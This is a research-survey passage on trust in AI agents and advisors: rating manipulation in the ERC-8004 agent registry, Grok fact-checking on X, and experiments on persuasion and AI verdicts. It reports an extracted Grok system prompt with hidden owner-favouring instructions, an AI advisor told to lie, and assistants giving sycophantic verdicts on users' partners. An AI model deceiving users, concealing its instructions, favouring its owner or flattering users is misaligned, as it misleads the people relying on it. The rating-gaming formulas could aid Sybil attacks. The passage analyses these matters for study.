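Only 3% of the agents on Ethereum, 4% on BSC and 15% on Base had a valid description file that listed at least one service. The study counted any listed service as live, so the share of agents with a working service may be lower. On Ethereum, 53% of agents had no link to a description file. On BSC, more than 49,000 agents used the same one-line description of a trading agent.

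Empty registrations are not necessarily fraudulent, because some platforms register numbers in bulk and assign them to users later. But they make the registry look much busier than it is. OB-David found in *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* that about 95% of the agents on Ethereum had received no client ratings by 9 June 2026. Zhang and colleagues report that the total number of registered identities has since passed 550,000.

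### Ratings on different scales

Xiong and colleagues set four conditions for a usable score. The ratings behind it must be comparable, a few inputs must not be able to move it far, each rating must reflect a real interaction, and manipulation must cost more than it gains. They mainly tested the simplest possible score, the average of all the ratings an agent has received, and found that it fails all four conditions.

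The ratings are not comparable because the registry accepts almost any number for any purpose. Some reviewers rate quality from 0 to 5, others rate it from 0 to 100, and others record whether a service responded, how long it took, or how many dollars it earned. If two fully satisfied customers enter 5 out of 5 and 100 out of 100, the average is 52.5, which looks mediocre.

An average rating can be misleading even when every number in it looks plausible, and averaging only ratings with the same tag doesn't always fix this. On Ethereum, 19 ratings had the tag "review". Their median was 4, but a quarter of them were 86 or higher, so reviewers had apparently used two different scales. Ratings that are obviously not scores out of 100 are rarer. On Base, fewer than 1% of ratings were negative or above 100, and most of those recorded revenue.

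### Moving an average with one rating

Suppose an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, and an attacker wants to change the average to *t*. A single rating of *x* is enough if

x = (n + 1) × t − n × m

If an agent has ten ratings averaging 95, the attacker can bring the average to zero by submitting one rating of 11 × 0 − 10 × 95 = −950. The registry accepts this rating because its only limit is 10³⁸. The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have reduced its average to zero. The attacker can use the same formula to raise a score.

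A scoring service can prevent this by ignoring values outside the range from 0 to 100. An attacker then has to submit several ratings of 100. The number needed to raise the average to *t* is

k = n × (t − m) ÷ (100 − t), rounded up

If two ratings average 80, it takes two more ratings of 100 to reach a threshold of 90 (2 × 10 ÷ 10 = 2). The four ratings then total 360 and average 90.

Having a larger number of honest ratings offers some protection, because an agent with 200 ratings averaging 80 would need 200 fake ratings of 100 to raise its average to 90. But few agents have 200 ratings. On each blockchain, the typical agent needed one rating of 100 to reach a threshold of 90, and between 68% and 88% of agents needed five or fewer. These figures cover only ratings that seemed to use a scale from 0 to 100.

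A cap also does little to protect an agent from its competitors. If ten ratings average 95, a single 0 from a competitor lowers the average to about 86, below the same threshold.

### Reviews without purchases

A rating can include proof of payment or a reference to a completed task, but 98.7% of ratings on Ethereum, 99.3% on Base and virtually all on BSC had neither. The registry doesn't check this evidence, so a reviewer can make it up.

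Reviewers might have paid without recording it, so Xiong and colleagues checked whether each reviewer on Base had ever sent the kind of digital-dollar transfer that x402 uses. Only 6.2% had, and they had written 5.1% of the ratings. This test is generous because it counts a payment to anyone, not just to the agent the reviewer rated. But it misses free services and other ways of paying, which were the designers' reasons for not requiring proof. The result shows that nobody can verify most of the ratings, but it doesn't show that most of them are false.

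### The price of a false rating

The median cost of submitting a rating was $0.055 on Ethereum, $0.0042 on BSC and $0.0027 on Base. The typical agent needed only one more rating to reach the threshold, so manipulating its score typically cost the same amount. Even the 200 fake ratings in the earlier example would cost only about $11 on Ethereum and $0.54 on Base.

Xiong and colleagues compared these costs with the payments agents had received. The median agent on Base with traceable payments had received $0.70 in total, 259 times the cost of one rating. However, an agent's past income doesn't measure what an attacker would gain by changing its score. The study didn't examine whether manipulated scores led to losses, and it doesn't show that anyone profited from them. Buyers may not have consulted the scores at all.

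### How the researchers looked for false reviewers

The registry's ban on rating one's own agent doesn't prevent Sybil attacks, because it applies only to accounts the registry already connects with that agent, and an owner can open a new account and rate the agent from there.

But a new blockchain account usually can't do anything until someone sends it money for fees, and that first payment is public. Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer's account to its first funder, then to that funder's first funder, and so on. They flagged reviewers whose money came from the same source, even if their accounts were on different blockchains. Then they removed the flagged reviewers' ratings to see what remained.

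| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with a flagged rating | 26.4% | 81.4% | 96.2% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

A common funder doesn't prove that one person controls the accounts. A cryptocurrency exchange can send money to thousands of unrelated customers, and a platform may pay its users' first fees. The researchers ignored smart contracts as funders, but an exchange can also pay from an ordinary account. The method can also miss attackers who fund each account from a different source. The percentages could therefore be too high or too low, and Xiong and colleagues describe the groups as "candidate" campaigns.

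On BSC, 20 accounts with the same funder wrote 21,863 ratings, about three quarters of the chain's total, including 6,295 in one day. On Base, one operator used a smart contract to fund 80 accounts. Each account gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the accounts had no later activity. About 41% of the rated agents on Base had no link to a description or service, so it is hard to see what a customer could have bought from them.

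Together, these findings are strong evidence that most ratings on BSC and Base are automated. It is less clear whether they are meant to deceive. For BSC agents that also had other ratings, removing the flagged ones typically raised the score by about 9 points, which is odd if the aim was to promote them. On Ethereum, removing the flagged ratings typically lowered the score by 11 points, and by 16 for agents that listed a service. That looks more like deliberate promotion of agents that customers might hire.

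Xiong and colleagues recommend replacing the average with a measure such as the median, which one extreme rating can't move far. But the median protects an agent's score only while most of its ratings are honest. If the flagged ratings are false, the median would fail for most agents on BSC and Base.

### The designers' reply

ERC-8004 warns that an unfiltered average is open to Sybil attacks, and the registry's averaging function requires the caller to list which reviewers to count. The standard's designers did not intend agents to decide whom to trust from the raw average. They expected outside services to develop reputations for the reviewers and compute better scores.

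Some services already filter the ratings. Quicknode (2026) describes an explorer that counts only ratings between 0 and 100 that have approved tags and have not been withdrawn. These rules exclude revenue figures and a rating of −950, but a fake rating of 100 can still pass.

The reply is a fair defense of the standard, which is meant to provide a public record rather than a verdict, but it doesn't help an agent that has to decide today whether to pay a stranger. Xiong and colleagues found that the reviewer reputations the designers were counting on did not yet exist. Filtering out false reviewers can't supply the missing evidence, so if an agent has no genuine ratings, every honest scoring service should report that it has no basis for a score. And if most agents end up using the same service to choose reviewers, that service becomes the central rater the designers wanted to avoid.

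### Limiting the money at risk

AgentValve limits how much money honest buyers can have at risk with any group of false identities, instead of calculating a score. Zhang and colleagues adapted the idea from Bazaar, an earlier system for online marketplaces.

Each agent extends a limited amount of trust, measured in money, to agents it has dealt with. A buyer can pay a seller only if a chain of these trust links connects them and has enough unused trust. A large payment can draw on several chains. The money goes straight to the seller, while the system reserves the same amount of trust on every link.

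The buyer's feedback determines what happens to the reserved trust. If the buyer is satisfied, the links regain their capacity and the buyer gains a direct link to the seller, worth the amount of the payment. If the buyer reports a problem, the reserved trust is permanently lost. If the buyer says nothing before a deadline, the links regain their capacity and no new link forms.

Suppose two honest agents each extend $10 of trust to a fraudster. The fraudster creates 1,000 fake agents that extend each other enormous amounts of trust. Any payment from an honest buyer to one of them still has to cross one of the two $10 links, so honest buyers can never have more than $20 at risk at once. In general,

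money at risk ≤ total trust that honest agents extend to dishonest ones

This sum excludes links among the fake agents, so creating more fake agents doesn't help the attacker. Zhang and colleagues proved the limit and tested it with up to 10,000 false identities. The money at risk stayed the same under AgentValve, but it grew in proportion to the number of identities under two simpler policies, one that counted positive ratings and one that added up the value of reported dealings.

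The limit applies at any one moment and doesn't cap total losses over time. If a victim doesn't notice the fraud before the deadline, the trust becomes available again and the fraudster can take another $20. A patient fraudster can also earn more trust by delivering good work and then cheat on a larger scale.

Dishonest buyers can also destroy trust between honest agents by falsely reporting problems. AgentValve limits this by making these buyers pay honest sellers first and by capping the length of a chain. With a cap of ten links, they can destroy at most $9 of trust between honest agents for each dollar they pay to honest sellers.

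Even limited damage could matter in a sparse network. Zhang and colleagues built a test network from payments between owners of registered agents on Ethereum. Removing its most central link cut off 11.8% of the pairs that had been able to reach each other, and removing the top five cut off 29.8%. The researchers assumed that an attacker could use up those links, which might be difficult.

### What honest newcomers pay

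A new seller has no trust links, so nobody can pay it. It must first pay a nonrefundable fee to receive the same amount of trust from a "TrustRoot", one of a few accounts that the system assumes are honest. A fee of $20 lets it have up to $20 of sales awaiting feedback at a time. It can reuse this capacity after each successful sale, and satisfied buyers can add to it.

A fraudster who pays a $20 fee and steals $20 gains nothing if the victims report the theft in time. But honest newcomers pay the same fee, as they would with the entry fees that Friedman and Resnick considered, and it is hardest on those with little money. New buyers don't pay it, and they can make their first purchase through a TrustRoot, but only from a seller that the TrustRoot already trusts enough.

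Each TrustRoot also has a limited budget, so a newcomer may be unable to join until someone tops it up. Whoever chooses the TrustRoots and sets their budgets therefore has some of the power of a central rater. If a TrustRoot turns out to be dishonest, the guarantee no longer holds as stated.

The system may also reject honest buyers' payments. The Ethereum test network had only 1,055 owners and 1,628 links. Zhang and colleagues sampled 100 payments of at most about $12 between owners connected by some chain of trust. For 44 of them, the network didn't have enough capacity by any route. The system approved 50 payments with generous limits on the length and number of chains, but only 13 with the tightest limits.

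These results are optimistic because the researchers treated every past payment as a satisfied purchase. They also left unconnected owners out of the sample, and fewer than 2% of all possible pairs had any chain between them. Both TrustRoots and a busier market would add links. In an artificial network of 8,192 agents with six links each, the system approved every sampled payment under the generous limits.

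The simplest payment, over a single direct link, costs about $0.04 to $0.21 in Ethereum fees, roughly three times as much as an ordinary transfer of digital dollars. That fee is small for a $50 job but large for a purchase of a few cents, the kind x402 was designed for.

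## Grok as a fact-checker on X

On the social network X, Grok is something close to the central rater that ERC-8004 was designed to avoid. Grok comes from xAI, which, like X, is one of Elon Musk's companies. Since March 2025, users who doubt a post have been able to reply "@grok is this true?" and get a public answer under the question.

### Who asks, and how often

*@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) counted 1,671,841 English-language fact-checking requests to Grok and Perplexity's accounts on X between February and September 2025. These requests made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots. People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while the opposite was true of Perplexity. Both bots were more likely to rate a post inaccurate if it came from a Republican-leaning account.

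*Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) sampled 169,137 exchanges in many languages from Grok's first three months of answering replies. About 18% of the prompts asked Grok to verify something. Most users (76.8%) appeared only once in the sample. The typical answer had 44 views and no likes, so a single wrong answer usually misleads few people besides the one who asked.

In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) drew a 10% random sample of replies to Grok from January and February 2026 that used phrases such as "is this true". The sample contained 47,899 requests, which implies a total of about 8,000 a day. A language model classed about a quarter of the requests as rhetorical or as containing no real question.

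Grok can confirm that a post is true, whereas Community Notes, X's other fact-checking system, displays only notes that call a post misleading. Volunteers write these notes and rate one another's. Of the 19,042 posts on which Grok gave a clear verdict, it judged 51.4% true. If those verdicts are roughly right, many users doubt accurate posts and need someone to confirm them. Grok is also faster. It typically answered in about a minute, while notes, on posts that eventually displayed one, typically appeared seven hours after the first question to Grok. Only 3.3% of the posts that users asked Grok about displayed a note.

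### How often Grok agrees with other checkers

Renault and colleagues had professional fact-checkers rate some of the same posts the bots rated. In the February 2026 version of their paper, Grok did clearly worse than another professional fact-checker would have. In a September version with more posts, which Wack and Warren cite, there was almost no gap. The table also shows comparisons with Perplexity and Community Notes.

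| Grok compared with | Posts compared | Date of posts or paper | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checkers, first version | 100 | Paper of February 2026 | 54.5% (fact-checkers with one another: 64.0%) |
| Fact-checkers, later version | 188 | Paper of September 2026 | 57.9% (fact-checkers with one another: 59.3%) |
| Perplexity's bot on X | All posts that both rated | February–September 2025 | 52.6% |
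| Perplexity's search model | 355 with clear verdicts from both | January–February 2026 | 82% |
| Displayed Community Notes | About 800 with a clear verdict from Grok | January–February 2026 | About 81% |

The figures near 50% look worse than they are, because the raters could also answer "uncertain". Grok and Perplexity's bot gave opposite verdicts, one true and the other false, on only 13.6% of posts. Wack and Warren's comparison with Perplexity leaves out unclear verdicts, which probably explains much of why its figure is higher.

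The last row is calculated from Wack and Warren's data. Among posts that a displayed note called misleading and on which Grok gave a clear verdict, Grok judged about four in five false. It judged the other 152 true, but not all of these verdicts contradict the notes. A language model classified 57% of the notes on these 152 posts as disputing the main claim and 37% as objecting to something else, such as the framing or missing context.

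None of these checkers is fully independent of the others. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) points out that note writers often rely on professional fact-checkers, whose articles Grok can also find. Wack and Warren warn that Grok and Perplexity may make the same errors, in which case their agreement makes them look more accurate than they are.

Breaking news is harder for Grok to check. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) describes users turning to Grok when fake and recycled war footage was widespread. In February 2026, the British charity Full Fact began routinely asking Grok, ChatGPT and several Gemini models neutral questions about claims it was about to publish articles on. It found multiple errors, including chatbots saying that footage from elsewhere was from Iran or Israel. These claims were probably harder to check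 than those in the average request, since fact-checkers choose claims that mislead people. Indicator, a news site about online deception, advises against trusting Grok on a single fast-moving story but thinks it may be right more often than wrong overall.

### Did Grok weaken Community Notes?

If Grok drives away Community Notes volunteers, X loses a check that doesn't depend on one model. According to Indicator, researchers Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou used data from the three months before Grok's launch to project how Community Notes would have developed without it. In the three months after the launch, the numbers of contributors, notes, ratings and requests for notes were all significantly below the projection. Renault and colleagues also saw a large drop in new notes, but say their data don't show that Grok caused it.

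A projection from one platform can't separate Grok's effect from the effects of other changes at the same time. Volunteers also had other reasons to stop. Indicator reports that about 90% of notes never appear on X and that contributors were showing signs of fatigue. Bobek and colleagues found that posts with more questions to Grok were no more or less likely to get a helpful note later. This is evidence against Grok's answers discouraging notes on particular posts, but Grok could still have led people to leave the program as a whole.

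X began letting AI systems write notes in September 2025, too late to explain the first drop. Indicator found that eight bots were writing half of the notes by May 2026. According to Wack and Warren's data, contributors wrote about 1,046,000 notes in 2024, 810,000 in 2025, and 877,000 in the first nine months of 2026. The number of notes has recovered, but a growing share comes from AI systems that may make some of the same mistakes as Grok.

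### The instruction to ignore Musk's critics

In February 2025, about two weeks before users could tag Grok in replies, an X user asked Grok who spread the most disinformation on the network. The user also asked it to print its instructions, eWeek reports. One instruction was to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". VentureBeat credits screenshots of the exchange to a user known as Wyatt Walls.

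A chatbot can invent instructions when someone asks for them, but xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin confirmed that this one was real. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that he blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI and had not yet absorbed xAI's culture. He said the employee had added the instruction without asking anyone, thinking it would help. He also said that Musk was not involved and that xAI removed the instruction as soon as users pointed it out.

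The only source for this explanation is xAI. Even if it is accurate, one employee was able to change which evidence Grok considered, and the company noticed only after users complained. The change also favored Musk, the company's owner, on a question where he had an obvious interest. Grok could mislead people without stating anything false, by giving a fluent answer that cited genuine sources but left out those that criticized Musk.

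xAI had a review process for such changes by May 2025, but it failed. Someone changed the reply bot's instructions at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, and Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to users. xAI called the change unauthorized and admitted that it had bypassed the review, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). The company promised extra checks and, as VentureBeat reports, began publishing Grok's instructions on the code-sharing site GitHub.

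### Telling Grok to distrust the media

Other changes to Grok's sources were official policy. According to PolitiFact, Musk had complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media". Fortune (2025) reports that an update in about May warned Grok not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media. *xAI updated Grok to be more ‘politically incorrect’* reports that on the evening of 6 July, xAI told Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased".

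Two days later, Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic replies. xAI apologized and revised the instructions, but kept the line about biased media and extended it to X users, The Decoder reports. On 11 July, xAI added an instruction not to blindly trust secondary sources such as the mainstream media, then reverted to an earlier version four days later. According to The Decoder, a New York Times analysis found that the changes had pushed Grok's answers to the right. For example, Grok said on 8 July that there were potentially infinite genders, and on 11 July that there were only two. That example concerns a political dispute, so it doesn't show whether Grok's fact-checks became less accurate.

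The July wording is defensible on its own. It applied to subjective viewpoints, not to all news reporting, and xAI also told Grok to look for sources representing all sides, as a careful reader might. But BusinessGhana's *xAI says it has fixed Grok 4's problematic responses* quotes a version that added "No need to repeat this to the user". Someone who read only Grok's answer would not have learned that Grok had started from this assumption.

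### One line for every user

When xAI edits Grok's system message, the new version applies to every user from the next question onward, without retraining. Yang and Menczer's experiment showed how far one sentence could shift a model's ratings of news outlets. At the rate Wack and Warren measured, an instruction left in place for a day would be present for about 8,000 fact-checking requests. It would change only the answers it was relevant to, but those would tend to shift in the same direction.

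Users are unlikely to notice when Grok skips a source, because the answer doesn't show the omission. By contrast, when Google marked the whole web as harmful in 2009, everyone saw the warning. Only 30.4% of the answers in Wack and Warren's sample named a source or gave a link, while 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches.

Publishing the instructions helps because outsiders can compare versions, date each change and object to it, which is why journalists could describe the July wording. But publication cannot prove that Grok is running the published text, or that the company has made no other changes. It also reveals little about the training data or the software that selects posts and search results for the model. For example, the instructions alone would not have revealed the outdated code that xAI blamed for the antisemitic replies. That code was in an update to the surrounding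 software, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*.

A model can also favor its owner without being instructed to. In July 2025, users noticed that Grok 4 searched for Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions, although The Decoder found no instruction to do so in the published text. Willison (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that Grok had no opinion of its own and, because it identified xAI as its maker, looked for what the company or Musk had said. xAI then changed the instructions to discourage this.

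Outsiders therefore have to test Grok's answers as well as read its instructions. They could ask Grok the same questions every day and record which sources it cites. This is easier than with a private assistant because Grok replies publicly. Indicator already runs a dashboard of the posts that attract the most requests.

So far, the owner's control over Grok looks real but far from complete. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* notes that Grok often contradicted Musk on immigration and transgender issues. Landymore's *Grok Calls Out Elon Musk for Chumming Around With an Actual Nazi* (2026) reports that Grok publicly criticized him in November 2026 for associating with a Nazi on X. These cases rule out a general ban on criticizing Musk. A narrower change, such as making Grok ignore a few news outlets on one subject, would be much harder to spot.

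### Does partisan distrust protect people?

A biased instruction might do less damage if Democrats distrust Grok. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) tested how people respond to fact-checks from politically slanted chatbots. They built two chatbots on GPT-5.1, one limited to left-leaning news sources and the other to right-leaning ones, and told each to reflect the matching ideology. Both also had to cite fact-checking sites such as Snopes where possible. Across two studies, 705 Americans rated their trust in eight political headlines from 1 to 5, discussed each headline with a chatbot, and rated it again. In the first study, 412 participants used both chatbots, and in the second, 293 chose one.

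| Headline and verdict | Change in trust, first study | Change in trust, second study |
|---|---|---|
| True headline, correct verdict | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True headline, called false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False headline, correct verdict | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False headline, called true | +0.45 | +0.27 |

The chatbots were right about 80% to 91% of the time, so they helped on the whole. But a wrong verdict on a true headline did about as much harm as a correct one did good. Leaving aside inconclusive answers, a chatbot that is right with probability *p* changes trust in a true headline, using the first study's figures, by an average of

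0.93*p* − 0.96(1 − *p*)

This is positive only if *p* is above about 51%. A chatbot with a good overall record can still do harm on a subject where its operator has skewed the sources, because *p* may be far lower there.

The chatbot's politics made little difference. In the first study, participants' trust in a true headline rose less when both the headline and the chatbot were far from their own views. For false headlines, the chatbot's politics had no detectable effect. Distrust therefore reduced the benefit people got from correct answers. Since the chatbots were usually right, the experiment is weak evidence on whether distrust also protects people from wrong answers. The experiment also had no group that rated the headlines twice without a chatbot, so some of the change may come from second thoughts or a wish to go along with the exercise.

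People may react more strongly to Grok's name. In a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that fact-checks from Grok and Perplexity made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks do. When participants knew which model had written the fact-check, their party affected their response to Grok but not to Perplexity. The chatbots in the study by He and colleagues had no famous owner, which may be why the chatbots' politics mattered less.

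Partisan distrust probably limits both the harm and the benefit of Grok, because it keeps some people from relying on its answers, whether those are skewed by a biased instruction or correct. It does little to protect the people who do rely on Grok. In He and colleagues' second study, 89% of liberals chose the left-leaning chatbot and 64% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one, and Grok's users on X already lean Republican. If xAI skewed Grok's sources toward Republican views, many of the people asking would be those with the least political reason to doubt the answer.

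## How people act on an advisor's verdict

A wrong verdict does harm only if someone follows it. Experiments suggest that users learn to ignore an advisor that keeps misleading them, but mainly when someone tells them the advisor was wrong.

### An advisor that is always wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments. Participants first answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, each with two possible answers. One question was when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day was half as big as on day 10 (the answer is day 9, not day 5). Participants got about half the questions right, as they would by guessing. They then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers.

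The researchers told the AI advisor which answer to argue for and allowed it to lie. In the first four conversations, it was always right, right half the time, or always wrong. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, and others got no feedback.

The table shows how many participants switched to the AI advisor's answer in the fifth conversation.

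| Participants | Final question | Feedback | Advisor had always been right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 123 students | One they were unsure about | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 128 students | One they were unsure about | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 106 students | One they had confidently got right | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 97 students | One they had confidently got right | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |
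| 140 online adults | One they were confident about, rightly or wrongly | Yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |

The third and fourth rows come from the same experiment, which assigned feedback at random. Without feedback, the consistently wrong advisor persuaded 48% of participants and the helpful one 38%, which suggests that people barely distinguished between the two. The gap could easily be due to chance, so it doesn't show that people prefer a bad advisor.

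The 67% in the third row reflects misplaced trust, because the advisor in that experiment always argued for the wrong answer in the last conversation, whatever its record. Two thirds of the participants who had seen it be right four times let it talk them out of a correct answer, although they had been about 95% sure of their answers on average. Feedback did not make people harder to fool overall. If half of all advisors had been good until the last conversation and half had been bad, 44% of participants would have switched to the wrong answer with feedback and 43% without it.

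Feedback tied people's trust to the advisor's record. This protects them from an advisor that has always been bad, but exposes them to one that has just become bad, for example because its operator changed a line of its instructions or because someone planted pages about one seller. Someone who corrupts an established AI advisor can exploit a reputation that others built, whereas a dishonest trader on eBay had to earn good ratings before exploiting them.

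### Noticing errors without acting on them

The students in the first row had watched the worst advisor fail four consecutive times and rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% still took its advice. They had little confidence in their own answers, and the researchers estimate that about 40% of participants would have switched by chance, but the advisor's arguments raised the share above that level.

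Students without feedback resisted some falsehoods. In the experiment with confident participants, when the advisor disagreed with them during the first four conversations, they accepted 81% of its true answers and 48% of its false ones. But those who rejected false answers did not come to distrust the advisor. Perhaps they were sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the advisor was unreliable.

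Participants also couldn't tell why an advisor was wrong. After seeing it fail, they thought an honest mistake about as likely as an instruction to mislead them. A shopper who notices one bad recommendation may likewise attribute it to a glitch, even if the assistant recommended the product because the seller pays a fee.

Across the four experiments, telling the truth made the AI more persuasive only with people who already had an opinion. The AI was about as persuasive when lying as when telling the truth to someone who was 50% confident, but about 17 percentage points more persuasive when telling the truth to someone who was 90% confident. People who ask whether an unfamiliar shop is safe usually have no firm opinion, so they are probably closer to the 50% case.

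Participants who said they knew more about physics, logic or probability were no harder to persuade on those subjects, while those who enjoy thinking hard were slightly harder to persuade. Flattery was correlated with successful persuasion, even when the researchers looked only at the advisor's opening message. But they did not assign flattery at random, so it may not have been the cause.

### AI advisors and human advisors

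The fourth experiment, with adults recruited online, compared GPT-5 with other participants who played the advisor. Everyone received feedback. Over all five conversations, participants ended up agreeing with the AI 83% of the time and with the human advisors 65% of the time. When the advisor disagreed with them in the first conversation, 83% switched to agree with the AI and 50% switched to agree with a human. People therefore did not need to see a good record from the AI before they began to trust it.

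A good record still made the AI more persuasive. It persuaded 90% of participants after four correct answers, compared with 55% after two correct and two wrong. The figures for human advisors were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance. The human advisors often did not understand why their assigned answer was right, and their bad explanations may have cancelled the benefit of a good record.

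A knowledgeable friend might do better than these strangers, but knowledge and practice may not be enough to match an AI's persuasiveness. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report that AI systems were more persuasive than professional canvassers, championship debaters and others across 18,978 conversations. The AI's advantage seems to come from supplying a lot of information quickly, since coached experts could tie with an AI limited to human speed and message length. GPT-5's messages in the advisor experiment were also about four times as long as people's. A long answer full of details about a seller can be more convincing without being more accurate.

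Another possible explanation is that people don't bother to argue with a machine. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which a language model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw little point in trying to persuade it. Jones and colleagues' results don't fit this explanation neatly. About half of their participants with a human advisor wrongly thought the advisor was an AI, and they were persuaded about as often as the rest. The advice itself may therefore have mattered more than whether participants thought it came from a person or an AI.

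### Students and quiz questions

The finding that people fail to spot a bad advisor without feedback comes only from undergraduates at one American university, the only participants who went without it. They earned nothing for correct answers, and the researchers told them not to look anything up. A shopper with $300 at stake may try harder and can search for the shop's name plus "scam". Each student also had only five short conversations with the advisor, in one sitting, while real users may consult an assistant for years.

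Other differences suggest that the experiments could understate the problem. Participants could work out the sourdough question by reasoning, whereas nobody can deduce whether a shop will send the shoes. The instructions also warned participants that the advisor might be wrong and told them to think critically. The exact percentages probably won't carry over to questions about sellers and sources. The role of feedback is more likely to carry over, because the same pattern appeared both when people found the questions hard and when they felt sure of their answers.

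### Accusing a stranger of lying

In *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024) tested the delegation of a judgment about people. They asked volunteers to write one true and one false statement about their weekend plans, and paid them £2 if a reader believed the false one. They then used the statements to train a lie detector built on BERT, an early Google language model.

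In May 2023, 2,040 other participants each read one statement and decided whether its writer was lying. They knew that half the statements were lies, and a correct decision earned £0.50. An accusation could cost the writer a bonus. One group judged without the algorithm, and a second always saw its verdict. The other two groups could request the verdict for £0.05, but the researchers blocked every request from one group and refunded the money.

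The last two columns of the table follow from the paper's figures and show accusations as a share of all judgments.

| Group | Right overall | Accused the writer | Correct accusations | False accusations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No algorithm | 46% | 19% | 8% | 11% |
| Could ask, but requests blocked | 48% | 23% | 11% | 12% |
| Verdict always shown | 56% | 30% | 18% | 12% |
| Could buy the verdict | 51% | 32% | 16% | 16% |
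| Algorithm alone | 67% | 64% | 40% | 24% |

Unaided judges did no better than chance, and they were too trusting given that half the statements were false. Showing the AI's verdict to everyone in one group more than doubled correct accusations and barely increased false ones. Julius-Maximilians-Universität Würzburg's *AI in Lie Detection* (2024) quotes von Schenk as warning that such tools could "significantly disrupt social harmony". But that group's extra accusations were nearly all justified, so the experiment is also evidence for delegation.

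People were much more likely to act on a verdict they had asked for. When the algorithm called a statement a lie, 85% of the judges who had bought the verdict accused the writer, compared with 40% of those who saw it without asking. About a third of judges asked when they could. Those who received the verdict accused the writer 58% of the time, compared with 28% for those whose requests the researchers blocked. The blocked judges accused only slightly more often than judges who never asked, and that gap could be chance, so a general tendency to accuse people probably doesn't explain most of the effect.

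Von Schenk and colleagues suggest that the algorithm makes the accuser less accountable. Falsely calling someone a liar hurts that person and embarrasses the accuser, so most people hold back. If the algorithm has already labeled someone a liar, the accuser can blame the algorithm. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not measure it. Judges who expected to feel guilty about a false accusation were no more or less likely to ask for the verdict, while those who thought the algorithm was better than people were more likely to ask. Some may have followed the verdict just because they thought it was good advice.

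Following the algorithm every time would have produced the highest accuracy but the most false accusations. It caught 81% of lies but called 47% of true statements lies. That rate of false accusation is tolerable only where lying is common. If 100 out of 1,000 people lied, the algorithm would correctly accuse about 81 of them and falsely accuse about 424 honest people. It would be right about 56% of the time, while someone who believed everybody would be right 90% of the time.

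BERT is far weaker than current models, so its accuracy doesn't show how well today's assistants judge honesty. It also gave only a one-word verdict. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, conversations persuaded 42% of the confident students, while a bare statement of the supposedly correct answer persuaded 17%. An assistant that explains why someone seems dishonest might therefore persuade more people than BERT did.

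### Verdicts on partners and relatives

People already ask assistants to judge those close to them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used language models to classify 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's picture of reality, replace the user's moral judgment with the assistant's, or lead the user to act against their own values. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

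Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Moderate or severe cases occurred in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software. When users handed over moral judgments, the assistant mostly judged character, usually that of someone in the user's life. It labeled partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave or block them. Users nearly always asked for these verdicts and rarely pushed back.

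An assistant that judges a partner typically has only the user's account of what happened. It can't ask the partner, and there may be no public reviews or company records to check the account against. In conversations that could distort a user's view of reality, the most common subject was what other people thought or intended, and the usual problem was that the assistant agreed with what the user already suspected. An assistant that does this is repeating the user's own opinion, so it adds no more evidence than Goldman's blind follower.

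These figures measure the potential for harm. They don't show how often the verdicts were wrong, and a user whose partner is violent may need to hear that she should leave. The researchers found signs of actual harm less often. In 0.048% of conversations a user seemed to have adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018% seemed to have acted against their values. In one cluster of about 50 cases, users had sent messages that the assistant drafted or coached, often to partners or relatives, and many regretted it. The true rates are probably higher, because the study examined one conversation at a time and many people never come back to say what happened.

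In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for harm received a larger share of positive ratings than average. Ratings were lower than average when users had visibly acted against their values and higher when they had adopted a distorted belief, presumably because most of them did not know it was distorted.

A thumbs-up right after a verdict shows that the user liked it, not that it was right. Developers who train models on such ratings may reward confident verdicts about people based on only one side of the story. Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's preference models, which score answers during training, on 360 artificial prompts and found that it neither strongly encouraged nor strongly discouraged the problem behavior.

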